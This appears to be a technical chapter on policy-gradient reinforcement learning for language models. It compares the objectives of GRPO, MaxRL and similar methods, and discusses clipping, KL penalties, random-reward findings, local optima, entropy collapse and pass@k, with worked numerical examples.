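Davis and Recht found a way to compare such algorithms when rewards are 0 or 1. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. In expectation, each algorithm follows the gradient of h(p) averaged over the questions, where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. By the chain rule, each question contributes h′(p)∇p to this average. Every algorithm therefore pushes towards a higher p on each question, and the algorithms differ only in the weight h′(p).

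| Algorithm | h(p) | Weight h′(p) | At p = 5% | At p = 50% | At p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | roughly log p | 1/p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | roughly 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

*Rejection sampling* trains the model to imitate only its correct answers. Like REINFORCE, it adds up ∇log π over the correct answers, but it divides the sum by the number of correct answers rather than the number sampled. Since roughly a fraction p of the answers are correct, its update is about 1/p times that of REINFORCE. REINFORCE follows ∇p on average, so rejection sampling approximately follows ∇p / p, which is the gradient of log p. GRPO divides the REINFORCE update by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for rewards of 0 and 1, and ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

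The last two rows describe the limit of very large groups. With groups of 8 answers and p = 5%, the weight for rejection sampling is (1 − 0.95⁸) / 0.05 = 6.7 instead of 20, because most groups contain no correct answer to imitate. GRPO's weight is about 2.5 instead of 4.6. Programs also add a constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that a large constant moves GRPO's objective closer to p.

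Every increasing function of p is highest at p = 1. If some policy answers every question correctly every time, it maximises all three objectives, and the choice between them affects only the route and speed of training. The same is true when there is only one question. When the model can't answer everything, however, the objectives can disagree. Suppose there are two questions and only three policies are available:

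| Policy | p on question 1 | p on question 2 | Average p | Average log p | Average 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 0.625 | −0.63 | 1.92 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0.600 | −0.51 | 1.77 |
| C | 100% | 22% | 0.610 | −0.76 | 2.06 |

REINFORCE favours policy A, which gives the most correct answers. Rejection sampling favours B, because the logarithm heavily penalises low success rates. GRPO favours C, because arcsin √p rises steeply near p = 0 and p = 1, so gaining the last few points on question 1 outweighs a larger drop on question 2.

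Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They add that the practical effect of using one of them instead is hard to predict when there are many questions.

### The case for the logarithm

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that log p is the better objective. In ordinary supervised learning, a classifier maximises the log-probability of the correct label, a principle called *maximum likelihood*. They contend that reinforcement learning replaced log p with p only because no one can calculate p directly when the model has to write out a solution first. They expand the logarithm as a series:

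$$\log p = -\left[(1-p) + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} + \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} + \dots\right]$$

In the series for log p, the term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Maximising p uses only the first term. Averaging over the correct answers in a group of N follows the gradient of the first N terms exactly. More samples therefore bring the objective closer to log p as well as reducing noise, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise. MaxRL uses this average and subtracts a baseline.

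Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where log p can be calculated exactly. The reward was 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched ordinary supervised training, while REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low initial success rate.

They then trained a small network on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat a REINFORCE-style method with 128, and with 16 attempts it beat GRPO with 128. In a third test, a 360-million-parameter language model trained on the same school maths problems for up to 50 passes. GRPO and the REINFORCE-style method were ahead at first and peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and ended higher.

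For the largest test, the researchers trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. The gap was larger when the models could try several times and a perfect verifier picked out a correct answer. In that setting, models trained with GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts to do equally well.

These results support giving more weight to hard questions when correct answers are rare. They don't prove that log p is the right objective in general, since a developer who cares about the share of correct first answers would want to maximise p. Weighting rare successes heavily is also risky when the verifier makes mistakes. If the only rewarded answer out of 16 is a false pass, MaxRL gives it as much weight as all the correct answers to an easier question combined.

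*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to rewards between 0 and 1. It maximises the log-probability that an answer's reward exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In practice, the answers that exceed a threshold share the credit for it equally. Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. All four share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, three share it from there to 0.5, and the best answer alone gets the remaining 0.5. Their weights are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.65. Under REINFORCE the weights would be 0.05, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25.

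This can matter when a mediocre result is easy to find. In a task where models had to speed up programs, those trained with GRPO and a REINFORCE-style method ended up copying the original program. The best of 1,024 attempts by the model trained with the new method ran 7.7 times as fast as the original.

### Clipping

Generating answers is expensive, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the current policy is no longer the policy that produced the batch, π_old. *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) corrects for the difference with a ratio for each token:

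$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

If a token is now 1.1 times as likely as when the model wrote it, its advantage counts 1.1 times. This correction becomes unreliable as the two policies move apart, so PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. GRPO normally uses the same formula with its own advantages.

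If ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10% when the model sampled it, a positive advantage lets updates from this batch raise its probability until it passes 12%. Beyond that, the token's term is constant and its gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the term stops lowering the probability once it falls below 8%. The limits only block movement in the direction the advantage favours, so a token that other updates have already raised above 12% still gets the full downward gradient if its advantage is negative.

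At the first update from a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Later updates from that batch follow a clipped objective, which the next batch replaces. Clipping therefore slows changes to the policy but doesn't limit their total size. If a token's probability starts at 10% and grows by a fifth of its current value with each batch, it passes 50% after nine batches.

But clipping doesn't slow all tokens equally. In one batch, a token with a probability of 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while one at 2% can gain only 0.4. This favours tokens the model already tends to write, so DAPO raises the upper limit separately from the lower one. The effect may often be small, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that clipping usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training.

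### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many developers also charge the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of ln(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. For one prompt, the objective becomes

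$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where β sets the size of the charge. We can find the best policy by defining

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. When we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

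$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only maximum.

Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer with probability 10%, the correct answer gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. At β = 0.5, the factor e^(1/0.5) is 7.39, and the best policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.9) = 45%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and that probability is 99.96%.

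| Reference model's success rate | Best policy at β = 0.5 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.995% |

At β = 0.5, the best policy answers the question in the middle row wrong more often than right, even if the network could easily learn to answer it correctly every time. A policy that is always right would earn a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The untrained reference model scores 0.1, and π\* scores 0.25. The penalised objective has a different maximum from J, so even perfect training would not achieve the highest possible reward. Developers accept the lower reward partly because the penalty also limits reward hacking.

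The formula also gives zero probability to any answer that the reference model would never give, whatever its reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, whereas J alone is the same however a policy divides its probability between them. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

A policy can reach the same probabilities without a penalty if training stops early. Chen and colleagues model an update as multiplying each answer's old probability by e^(ηA), where η is the step size, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the advantages are exact and not divided by the standard deviation, at η = 0.1 the model in the example reaches 45% after 20 updates and 99.96% after 100. Without the KL penalty, the policy would continue towards 100% instead of staying at π\*.

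Developers who train with verifiers often set β to zero. Shao, Li and colleagues did so in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) because they worried less about drift when a verifier supplies the reward, and because other researchers had found better results without the penalty.

### When the reward is random

With a coin-flip reward, which gives every policy the same J, the expected gradient is zero. The reward R doesn't depend on the answer y, so the average of their product splits into two averages:

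$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 0$$

The second average is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. GRPO's normalisation doesn't change this result, because the advantages are still unrelated to the answers and average zero. Any single update can still move the policy, but on average the updates don't favour any direction. We might therefore expect random rewards to make a model drift randomly or get worse.

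Shao and colleagues found otherwise when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
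| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The result didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo2 models, which gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even for the Qwen model, rewards unrelated to correctness had little effect on problems from the 2025 AIME competition, which appeared after the model's training data had been collected.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. Its answers with code were right 61% of the time, far more often than those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. When the researchers instead made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," its accuracy rose by 15 points. Encouraging code doesn't help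 every model, however. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Shao and colleagues attributed the way random rewards can strengthen a model's habits to clipping, which upsets the balance between random pushes up and down. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping removes further pushes up but not pushes down, so the average push is downwards. Below the lower limit, the average push is upwards. With ε = 0.2, a token at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping can only push it up on average. A token at 2% has an upper limit of 2.4%, which it can pass, so clipping can also push it down. Common tokens therefore tend to become more common. In the researchers' tests, random rewards gave no reliable improvement without clipping, though some runs improved by chance. Their 2026 revision names this clipping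 bias as the explanation.

Chen and colleagues dispute it. When they trained the same model with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. Runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse. Clipping did make the model's outputs more predictable, but more predictable outputs weren't always more accurate. On harder training problems, the model's accuracy rose and fell with no clear trend.

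They propose instead that strong models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so fewer wrong answers receive a reward by luck. In their tests, a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers did improve, and a smaller Qwen model didn't. But the mathematics can explain why random rewards disturb strong models less, but not why those models improve. For a group with c correct answers out of G, they calculate that random rewards reduce the correct answers' total advantage by c(G − c)/G on average. A perfect verifier would have given those answers exactly that total, so the expected advantage left over is zero for strong and weak models alike.

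Another explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the test questions were in the model's original training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards help the model retrieve answers it has memorised. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

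Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues obtained their gains on synthetic problems. They also compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and a slightly later one that had just begun training on more specialised data and whose accuracy had roughly doubled. Both learned from the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards. When the earlier version wrote the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version wrote them, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. The quality of the answers can't explain this difference between the versions, which must come from what each had already learned.

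Mao and colleagues even replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. But these gains are unreliable. Across twelve model versions from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

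The choice of prompts also matters during training. In small, controlled experiments, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that random rewards on a broad range of prompts made outputs more random and destroyed abilities the model already had.

Some of the reported gains may also reflect low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that studies of this kind often measured the untrained model under poor conditions, and that training should at least beat the gain from a better prompt. In their own follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues found that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training.

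*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The evidence that the gains draw on the model's existing habits is stronger than the evidence for any one mechanism, because a single sentence about Python produced most of the gain that random rewards did. A rise in accuracy during training is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything. A developer can check by repeating the run with coin-flip rewards and seeing how much accuracy still rises.

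## Global optima, local optima and plateaus

A policy gradient update makes a small change to the policy that should raise the objective. Many such updates can still end at a poor policy, and a training curve can stop rising for several reasons.

- At a *global optimum*, no other available policy does better on the objective. A policy is available if some setting of the parameters produces it.
- At a *local optimum*, no small change improves the policy, although a distant policy may be better.
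- On a *plateau*, small changes would help, but the gradient is too small, or useful samples are too rare, for training to make visible progress.

### A local optimum worked by hand

Suppose the can robot passes two forks on each trip and has to turn left with the same probability p at both. Two left turns pay 1, two right turns pay 2, and one of each pays 0. The objective is

$$J(p) = p^2 + 2(1-p)^2$$

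and its slope, 6p − 4, is negative below p = 2/3 and positive above it.

| p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.667 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |

From p = 0.6, gradient ascent lowers p towards 0 and J approaches 2. From p = 0.7, it raises p towards 1 and J approaches 1, half of what the robot could earn. To reach the better policy from there, the robot would have to pass through policies with a lower J.

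At p = 0.9, the robot still turns right at both forks in 1% of its trips and receives the reward of 2, so it doesn't fail for lack of finding the higher reward. But a right turn at one fork usually comes with a left turn at the other, so trips that start with a right turn earn 0.2 on average, while trips that start with a left turn earn 0.9. The update therefore makes right turns less likely. Sampling more trips would measure the slope more accurately but wouldn't change its sign.

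The trap exists because both forks share one probability. Suppose the robot instead has separate probabilities for the first fork, for the second fork after a left turn, and for the second fork after a right turn. A robot that always turns left can first learn to follow a right turn with another right turn. This doesn't change J, because the robot never turns right at the first fork. After that, every increase in the probability of turning right at the first fork raises J, from 1 up to 2.

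*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives a similar example with two places, left and right. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per step, staying on the right carries none, and each move between them carries a penalty of 2. If later penalties count enough, the best policy is always to choose right. But suppose the agent must choose right with the same probability q in both places. Its long-run average penalty per step is (1 − q)(1 + 3q), which rises from 1 at q = 0 to 1.33 at q = 1/3, then falls to 0 at q = 1. An agent that starts with q below 1/3 therefore learns to always choose left.

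### A plateau worked by hand

In another example, a softmax policy has three actions and a separate logit for each. The slope of J with respect to an action's logit is the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds J. Here J is 0.7994.

| Reward | Probability | Slope of J in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | +0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 99.8% | +0.0006 |
| 0 | 0.1% | −0.0008 |

The second action's logit rises faster than the best action's, because the worst action pulls the average slightly below 0.8. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the best action becomes less likely for about 1,000 updates, until the worst action is rare enough. The best action's probability passes 50% only after nearly 6,000 updates. J rises throughout, so this is not a local optimum, but a plot of J would look flat for most of that time. If both rare actions started at 0.01%, reaching 50%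 would take about ten times as long.

Sampling makes the plateau harder to leave. The policy tries the best action once in 1,000 attempts, so a batch of 8 contains it less than 1% of the time. Most batches consist entirely of the second action, and GRPO makes no update from such a batch because its rewards are all equal.

### What researchers have proved

For years, the standard guarantee was only that policy gradients approach a point where the slope is zero. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved much more for a special case. Gradient ascent on a softmax policy converges to the global optimum if the learning rate is small enough and

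- the policy is *tabular*, meaning that it has a separate parameter for each action in each state
- every update uses the exact gradient
- every state has some chance of being the starting state.

The last condition matters because a policy learns slowly about states it seldom visits. Suppose the robot with three separate probabilities turns left 99.9% of the time in every situation. If all trips start at the first fork, the slope towards following a right turn with another is about 0.000002. If half of the trips start just after a right turn, the slope is about 0.001, or 500 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that methods of this kind can't avoid depending on the starting states, even with exact gradients.

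Their theorem for plain gradient ascent doesn't limit how many updates are needed. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that after t updates, the gap between J and its maximum is at most a constant divided by t. They also proved that the gap can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t, so halving it eventually takes about twice as many updates. For a problem with one state and K actions, a policy that starts with equal probabilities has a gap of at most 5K²/t at a learning rate of 0.4. With three actions, 450 updates guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

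The constant is 5/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has, so it is far larger from a bad start. In the plateau example c is about 0.00086, and the theorem guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 67 million updates. The gap actually reaches 0.1 after about 15,000 updates at that learning rate, so the guarantee is very loose.

With many states, even the true number of updates can be enormous. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) describes a theorem by Gen Li and colleagues about problems with discount factors γ above 0.96. To get within 0.15 of the best return in some of these problems, softmax policy gradient needs a number of updates that grows as the number of states raised to a power, and that power grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). Convergence to a global optimum is still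 guaranteed in these cases, but it would take too long to be practical.

*Natural policy gradient* avoids much of this delay. For a tabular softmax policy, it multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηA) and rescales, so a rare action grows by the same factor as a common one with the same advantage. In the plateau example with η = 1, the best action overtakes the second after about 35 updates instead of nearly 6,000. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the number of updates this method needs doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

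### Sampling and exploration

Natural policy gradient's speed advantage over plain softmax policy gradient depends on exact gradients. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods when each update uses one sampled action. Plain softmax policy gradient still converges to the best action in probability, but natural policy gradient has a positive chance of settling permanently on a worse one.

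For example, suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.8, and the policy starts at 50% for each. Without a baseline, the natural policy gradient update raises the sampled action's logit by its reward divided by its probability. If the first sample is the worse action, its logit rises by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and its probability becomes 83%. A second sample of the same action raises its probability to 93%, and a third raises it to 97%. The policy has about a 36% chance of never trying the better action.

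Mei and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general in their setting. Without outside information about which action is best, a method that converges faster than 1/t must sometimes fail. They suggest running several copies of the fast method from different starting points. If each copy fails 40% of the time, five independent copies will all fail about 1% of the time.

*Exploration* means trying actions that currently look worse in order to learn about them. A common way to encourage it is to add an *entropy bonus* to the objective. *Entropy*, the average of −ln π, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is 0 when one action is certain, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when three actions are equally likely, and only 0.016 in the plateau example. The 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues shows that, with exact gradients, adding a bonus of τ times the entropy makes the gap shrink exponentially instead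 of as 1/t.

The bonus also changes which policy is optimal. With one state, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), just as under a KL penalty whose reference model gives every action the same probability. At τ = 0.1, the three actions get probabilities of 88%, 12% and almost 0, and the average reward is 0.976. Developers who want the full reward have to reduce the bonus towards the end of training.

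### When actions share parameters

A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are situations it can face, so it can't adjust each probability separately. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, studied this limitation using four actions with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6 and a policy with only two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. In one example, the actions' scores are −2θ₂, θ₂, −θ₁ and 2θ₁. A very negative θ₂ makes the best action almost certain, but from the starting point they chose, policy gradient ended at the second action, with a reward of 8.

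To get from there to the best action, θ₂ has to pass through 0, where the first two actions have equal scores and the average reward is at most about 7.7 for any θ₁. This is a true local optimum. With the scores of the second and third actions swapped, policy gradient reached 9 from every start, though one run took 8.5 million updates. Natural policy gradient needed 85 updates from the same start, but it failed on another arrangement where ordinary policy gradient succeeded.

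Plain policy gradient provably converges if the parameters can rank the actions in the same order as their rewards and the actions' features meet a further condition. Without such conditions, the number of poor local optima can grow exponentially.

These results guarantee nothing for a large language model. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt and partial response, and there are more possible 500-token responses than any training run could sample. Its updates come from noisy batches, and often from objectives other than J. Nobody has shown that its scores meet the ordering conditions.

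The counterexamples also don't prove that large networks get trapped in local optima. At a local optimum, no small change to the parameters improves the objective, which may be less common with billions of parameters than with two. Most of the evidence on how often networks get trapped comes from observing how training changes a model's outputs.

### How reinforcement narrows a model's outputs

Suppose a model answers a question with a correct solution A 60% of the time, a different correct solution B 30% of the time, and a wrong one 10% of the time. J depends only on the combined probability of A and B. An exact update at a learning rate of 1 raises A's logit by 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06 and B's by 0.03, and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.09. The new probabilities are 61.4%, 29.8% and 8.8%. B has become less likely although it is correct, because A was more common and its logit rose more.

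Random variation in sampling can also narrow the range of a model's outputs. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with every response rewarded equally. Equal rewards favour no response, so the expected update is zero. A single update can raise or lower entropy, but random updates lower it on average if the entropy function meets a condition on its shape. They got the same result when every response received a reward of −1, although one might expect that to spread the probabilities out.

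As entropy falls, alternatives to the usual response become too rare to sample, and the model enters the kind of plateau described above. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether preventing this fall improves training. They trained 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 90 tasks from AppWorld, where a model writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps. They ran each method three times and tested on 168 normal tasks and 417 harder ones.

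Two of the methods control entropy directly. Whenever entropy falls below its starting level, REPO-R increases the reward for rare successful tokens and reduces the penalty on rare unsuccessful ones. ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit to control entropy. RLOO is close to plain REINFORCE. Its baseline is the average reward of the other responses in the group, and it uses each batch for only one update.

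| Method | Entropy change, 8B | Normal / harder tasks solved, 8B | Entropy change, 32B | Normal / harder tasks solved, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −64% | 46% / 21% | −57% | 67% / 46% |
| GRPO with REPO-R | −9% | 49% / 25% | +7% | 73% / 54% |
| DAPO | +40% | 51% / 28% | +298% | 73% / 52% |
| ADAPO | −2% | 53% / 30% | +102% | 78% / 58% |
| RLOO | +4% | 53% / 32% | −36% | 77% / 61% |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison, because REPO-R differs from GRPO only in how it treats entropy. REPO-R scored higher in all four tests. Final entropy alone predicts little about performance. On the larger model, RLOO lost a third of its entropy but still solved more of the harder tasks than any other method. Petrenko and colleagues found that a model's entropy throughout training was a better guide than its final value.

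In another experiment, models trained on one kind of problem and then on another. Those that had lost their entropy under GRPO in the first stage did much worse in the second, whichever kind of problem came first.

Preserving entropy did not always help. On AIME maths problems, the 8B models' scores were within a few points of each other. Training the 32B model with DAPO raised entropy about sixfold, but the model solved 43% of the 2024 problems, compared with 51% when trained with GRPO. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's developers had already trained it heavily on such problems, which would leave little to discover.

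Rounding caused some of the entropy collapse. Standard software stored token probabilities with too few digits, which changed the clipping of a small share of tokens (fewer than 0.1%). After the researchers fixed this and switched to a more precise number format, DAPO's entropy on the 8B model rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

Too much entropy can be just as damaging. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied four combinations of model and dataset in which the reward suddenly fell by more than half and stayed low. In all four, entropy rose sharply at the same time. They estimated how each token's update would change entropy, and found that removing the updates that would raise entropy most kept training stable in every case. When they also removed the updates that would lower it most, training collapsed earlier than with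 no filter, after about 250 steps instead of 500 in one case.

These four settings were chosen because training collapsed in them, so the result doesn't show how often collapse comes with rising entropy. But it does show that more entropy isn't always better. Although a policy needs some entropy to avoid repeating itself, too much makes it lose the behaviour that earned its rewards.

### New solutions, or old ones more often

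If training mainly strengthens responses the model already gives, it may never produce a solution the original model could not have found. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. When rewards are 0 or 1, pass@1 is the average success rate, which J measures on the training problems. A high k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

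Pass@1 and pass@128 can move in opposite directions. Suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and the trained model solves them 90% and 0% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, training has raised the chance of success in one attempt (pass@1) from 16% to 45%, but lowered the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts (pass@128) from 96% to 50%.

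Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, code or questions about images. The trained versions were better at k = 1, in one case by nearly 30%, but the original models caught up and overtook them when k reached tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

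Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that the models could still solve. The original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's responses, did let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

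Pass@k can fall without J falling, because J includes no bonus for variety. But a fall in pass@k is evidence that training hasn't reached a global optimum. If a model stops solving a training problem it used to solve 2% of the time, and the network is capable of solving both that problem and the others, a better policy exists and training has moved away from it. MaxRL, which gives more weight to hard problems, kept far more of the model's breadth than GRPO did, so this narrowing isn't inevitable.

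Some researchers replied that the runs had been too short. In the 2025 paper ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for about 2,000 updates and reported that it solved some problems the original model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of the training problems also matters, and that a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond what it could do at the start. This is plausible when the model learns steps from easier problems that let it solve harder ones often enough for correct answers to appear in its samples.

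No finite test can show whether an ability is entirely new. A softmax model gives every possible response some probability, so after 1,024 failed attempts we can't tell whether a solution is impossible or appears once in 100,000 attempts. It is more useful to ask which rare solutions training can make common.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, answer it for a simplified model that already has all the skills it needs and has to learn which one to use at each step. Only the final answer earns a reward. For each skill and step, they define the *task-advantage ratio*:

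$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model uses this skill at this step})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{it uses another skill})}$$

The average update makes the skill more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

If a model picks the right skill half the time in a 20-step task, and each wrong choice halves its chance of success, a flawless solution appears about once in a million attempts. But the success rate is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, because the model can recover from mistakes, so nearly all the early rewards go to flawed solutions. At each step, though, the right skill appears in two thirds of the successes and only half of all attempts, so ρ is 2 and training favours it. Barzilai and colleagues proved that when the right skill always has such an advantage, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps.

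Other tasks give no credit for being partly right. In a *parity* problem, the model must work out which bits in a string determine the answer. A correct choice about one bit helps only if every other choice is also correct, because any wrong combination gives the right answer half the time. With 10 bits, making one choice correctly and the rest at random raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.1%. This advantage halves with each additional bit, so training time grows exponentially.

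They also give an example that has a local optimum. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 twice is always correct, while writing 2 twice is correct only when the prompt is 1. If the model writes 1 with probability p at each step, whatever the prompt, its success rate is p² + ½(1 − p)². This is the two-fork problem with different rewards. A model that starts with p above 1/3 learns to be right every time, and one that starts below 1/3 ends up right half the time.

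The paper assumes the skills already exist, so it leaves open whether reinforcement learning can create them. But it weakens the argument that training can only repeat what the original model could already do. The original model could technically have produced a flawless 20-step solution, but nobody would have found one in 1,024 samples. Yue and colleagues' results describe what particular runs did to models from 2025 and earlier and don't establish a limit for the method.

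### When a training run ends

Training software has no test for a global optimum. Developers stop a run when they have used up the compute budget, when the reward curve looks flat, or when results on held-out problems stop improving. They often keep the best earlier version of the model instead of the last one. Petrenko and colleagues used separate validation tasks to choose the version for AppWorld. For AIME they had no validation set and chose the version with the best test score, which somewhat inflates those scores.

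Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict where a curve will flatten. They held out 1,000 maths problems and measured the average success rate on them every 100 updates, with 16 responses per problem. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute spent, R₀ the success rate at the start, and A the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. For example, let R₀ be 0.35, A 0.61, B 1 and C_mid 2,000 GPU-hours. The success rate is then 0.48 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.58 after 16,000 and 0.605 after 100,000.

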